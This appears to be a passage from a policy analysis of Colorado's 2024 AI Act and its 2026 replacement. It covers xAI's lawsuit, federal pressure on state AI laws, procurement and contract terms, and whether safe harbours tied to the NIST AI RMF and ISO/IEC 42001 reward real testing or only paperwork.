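Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the act in May 2024 but complained at the time that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A year later, Polis, the attorney general and several other Colorado politicians asked legislators to delay it until January 2027, according to a complaint against the state by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2026). In a special session in August 2025, legislators delayed the start from 1 February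 to 30 June 2026.

The governor set up a working group that October. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the group released a proposal in mid-March 2026 and that the legislature later adopted it almost word for word.

xAI sued in April 2026, before the legislature had acted. It made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and its instructions to the model to suit the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later.

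On 27 April the court approved an agreement between xAI and the attorney general. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) explains that the attorney general may not enforce the act or investigate violations until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers replacement legislation passed in the same session. The legislature replaced the act before the court had ruled on the constitutional claims.

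Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Its clause repealing the old provisions takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the 2024 act's duties began on 30 June 2026 and last six months. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026) nonetheless gives the common account, that the act was repealed before it took effect. The difference matters less in practice because the court order stops the attorney general, the only person who can enforce those duties, from acting on them.

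#### What the new law dropped and why

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST or ISO. It imposes no duty of reasonable care and requires no risk management programme or impact assessment, and companies no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general. It also removes the affirmative defence and states that complying with the new law "does not constitute a defense to" violations of other laws.

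The remaining requirements mostly concern the person affected. From January 2027, the lender must tell applicants that it uses an automated system to help decide on loans. If it refuses someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The applicant can ask the lender to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the application, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system, must look at the relevant evidence and may not simply accept the system's output. The lender must also keep records of its compliance for at least three years.

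The official reason for the change was the burden on business. The sponsors say in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) that the bill protects consumers without making the rules "onerous" for developers and businesses. Davis Wright Tremaine also mentions xAI's lawsuit and extensive industry opposition to the old act.

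Still, the bill had support from advocacy groups as well as industry. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026), a record of a Senate committee hearing, lists the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a disability coalition and the Colorado Technology Association among the supporters. Consumer Reports, a union local and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. The summary lists no witness as opposing the bill outright. Some consumer advocates may have preferred a narrower law that would take effect to a broader one that legislators kept postponing.

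The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, was more critical. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls the deleted duties important safety and testing requirements and points out that many organisations likely to use such systems are exempt from the new ones. The criticism has merit because, under the new law, a refused applicant will learn about one decision, but nobody has to compare error rates across thousands of applicants. The lender could send every notice on time even if the model wrongly flagged older borrowers five times as often as younger ones.

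Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, and the new act divides fault between the developer and the user of a system according to each one's share. But someone has to suspect discrimination before suing, and a discriminatory pattern is hard to see from a single refusal.

### Federal pressure on state laws

President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026), the order named the Colorado statute. It also directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

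The Colorado case was the first in which the federal government tried to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to the National Law Review. The government challenged the act even though it cited a federal agency's own framework, the AI RMF. The dispute centred on the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the references to the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 disappeared along with that duty.

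Federal pressure on state AI laws continued after Colorado changed its law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still cited Colorado's repealed ban on algorithmic discrimination. In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the court refused to block that law, mainly because xAI had delayed in suing and had not shown irreparable harm, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (AI Challenge Watch, 2026), an entry in an online tracker of lawsuits over AI laws. xAI has appealed.

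The Minnesota law doesn't depend on either framework, so the case is relevant here mainly as a sign that federal support does not guarantee victory. The laws in Texas, Montana and California use voluntary texts in different ways, so a successful challenge to one would not automatically defeat the others. For example, a duty to publish a safety framework raises questions about compelled speech, whereas the Texas defence is optional. But if Congress or a court removed the underlying state duties, the references to standards would also lose their legal force, and the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 would again be purely voluntary in those states unless a contract required them.

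### Government buyers and private contracts

Buyers can make a standard binding without a new law. A supplier that promises in a contract to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 has to do so or risk losing the sale.

The US government is a large buyer of AI, but its general purchasing rules do not require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. For uses with a high impact on people's rights or safety, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. A third memorandum, from December 2025, directs agencies buying large language models to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as model descriptions and acceptable use policies.

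For a particular purchase, an agency may still ask for a certificate or for use of the AI RMF, and the federal preference for consensus standards gives it a reason to consider both. But a certificate would not relieve the agency of its duty to test a high-impact system. This division of labour is sensible because the agency, unlike the certification body, knows how it will use the system.

Purchasing terms can matter more than state law. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, exempted AI systems bought for the federal government, except those used in decisions about jobs or housing. Any protection from the exempt systems would have had to come from the contract and federal rules.

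Private buyers often have more freedom to write their own terms. Suppose the bank that funds the lender considers three clauses:

- "The lender shall use the NIST AI RMF."
- "The lender shall hold a valid, accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes the credit-scoring model."
- "Every quarter, the lender shall report the model's error rates by age group, and the bank may appoint a statistician to check them."

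The bank would have trouble enforcing the first clause, because the lender could satisfy it with a small part of the framework. The bank can easily check the second by reading the certificate and looking up its status, and this clause prevents the lender from leaving the model out of scope. Only the third gives the bank figures about the model itself, but it costs more and the bank needs someone who can interpret the results.

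A certificate is therefore most useful as a first filter. A bank with 40 possible partners might ask all of them for certificates and test only the models of the three it likes best. But a small lender with an excellent model may be unable to afford certification and so never have its model tested. The bank could avoid this by accepting good test results in place of a certificate.

The refused applicants usually can't enforce the contract between the bank and the lender because they aren't parties to it. If the bank is satisfied with a certificate, the applicants have no say. Under Colorado's new law, if the lender had bought its model from a vendor, neither company could use a contract to pass on liability for its own unlawful discrimination. The vendor would be liable only for uses it had intended, advertised or agreed to, so Shook, Hardy & Bacon advise companies to define those uses clearly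 in their contracts.

### Whether a safe harbour rewards care or paperwork

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote in *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* that Colorado's 2024 act had "strong safe harbors".

Supporters of such rules have a good argument about incentives. If a company tests its model for discrimination and finds some, the attorney general could use the test records as evidence against it, while a company that never tests has no such records. Testing becomes less risky if the law protects companies that find and correct faults. Companies can also learn from recognised frameworks what work the state expects, which the phrase "reasonable care" alone does not make clear.

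Critics reply that companies will produce the cheapest proof the law accepts. Suppose a lender can spend $100,000 on careful testing and corrections or $20,000 on policies and assessments copied from templates. If both earn the same protection, the lender saves $80,000 by choosing the documents. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which advises businesses, seems to have had this in mind when it contrasted the clear rules in Colorado's new law with "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks".

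The statutes differ a good deal in what a company has to show. The argument from incentives is strongest where the company must show that it found and fixed something, and the argument about paperwork is strongest where it only has to show that it has a programme.

| Law | What the company has to show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | For the defence: it found and cured the violation, and otherwise complied with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 or an accepted alternative | Replaced in May 2026 |
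| Colorado, 2026 | It gave the required notices, corrections and human reviews, and kept records | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Texas | For the defence based on a framework: it found the violation through internal review and substantially complied with the framework | In effect since January 2026 |
| Montana | It has a reasonable risk policy that considers a recognised framework | Enacted in 2025 |
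| California | It published a safety framework, described its approach to standards and followed what it published | In effect since January 2026 |

The defence in Colorado's 2024 AI law required more than paperwork, because a company also had to discover and cure the violation. Its weakness was the requirement to be "otherwise in compliance" with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, neither of which sets a performance level. A company could have spent a lot of money proving that its records matched ISO/IEC 42001 without making its model any fairer.

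The Texas defence is less demanding. It requires a company to discover the violation but does not mention correcting it, although a separate provision gives companies 60 days to do so after the attorney general notifies them. The defence is also odd in a law about intentions, because a company that deliberately built a discriminatory system would hardly need an internal review to discover the discrimination. It makes more sense for a large company in which one team broke the law without the managers' knowledge.

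Montana's duty comes closest to rewarding paperwork, because a company can consider a framework and then do little with it. California's law gives outsiders more evidence, because they can compare what a developer published with what it did. But modest promises are easier to keep than ambitious ones, so the law may discourage developers from publishing detail.

Colorado's new law is the easiest of these to check. The attorney general can ask for the lender's files on 200 refused applicants and count how many received an explanation within 30 days. ArentFox Schiff reports a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation, so if the lender sent no explanations and a court treated each missing one as a violation, the penalty could reach $4 million. No one would have to decide what it means to comply with the AI RMF. However, the count would not show whether the model is accurate or fair.

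Nobody can say from experience which argument is right about AI, because Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 act, so no court ever tested the defence. The Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that honest checking matters more than having a report. A legislature that wanted to try again could keep the requirement to find and cure violations, but use a narrower test instead of compliance with a named framework. For example, the lender might have to show that it had compared error rates by age every quarter, that someone it did not choose had repeated a sample of the calculations, and that the gap had shrunk after the correction.
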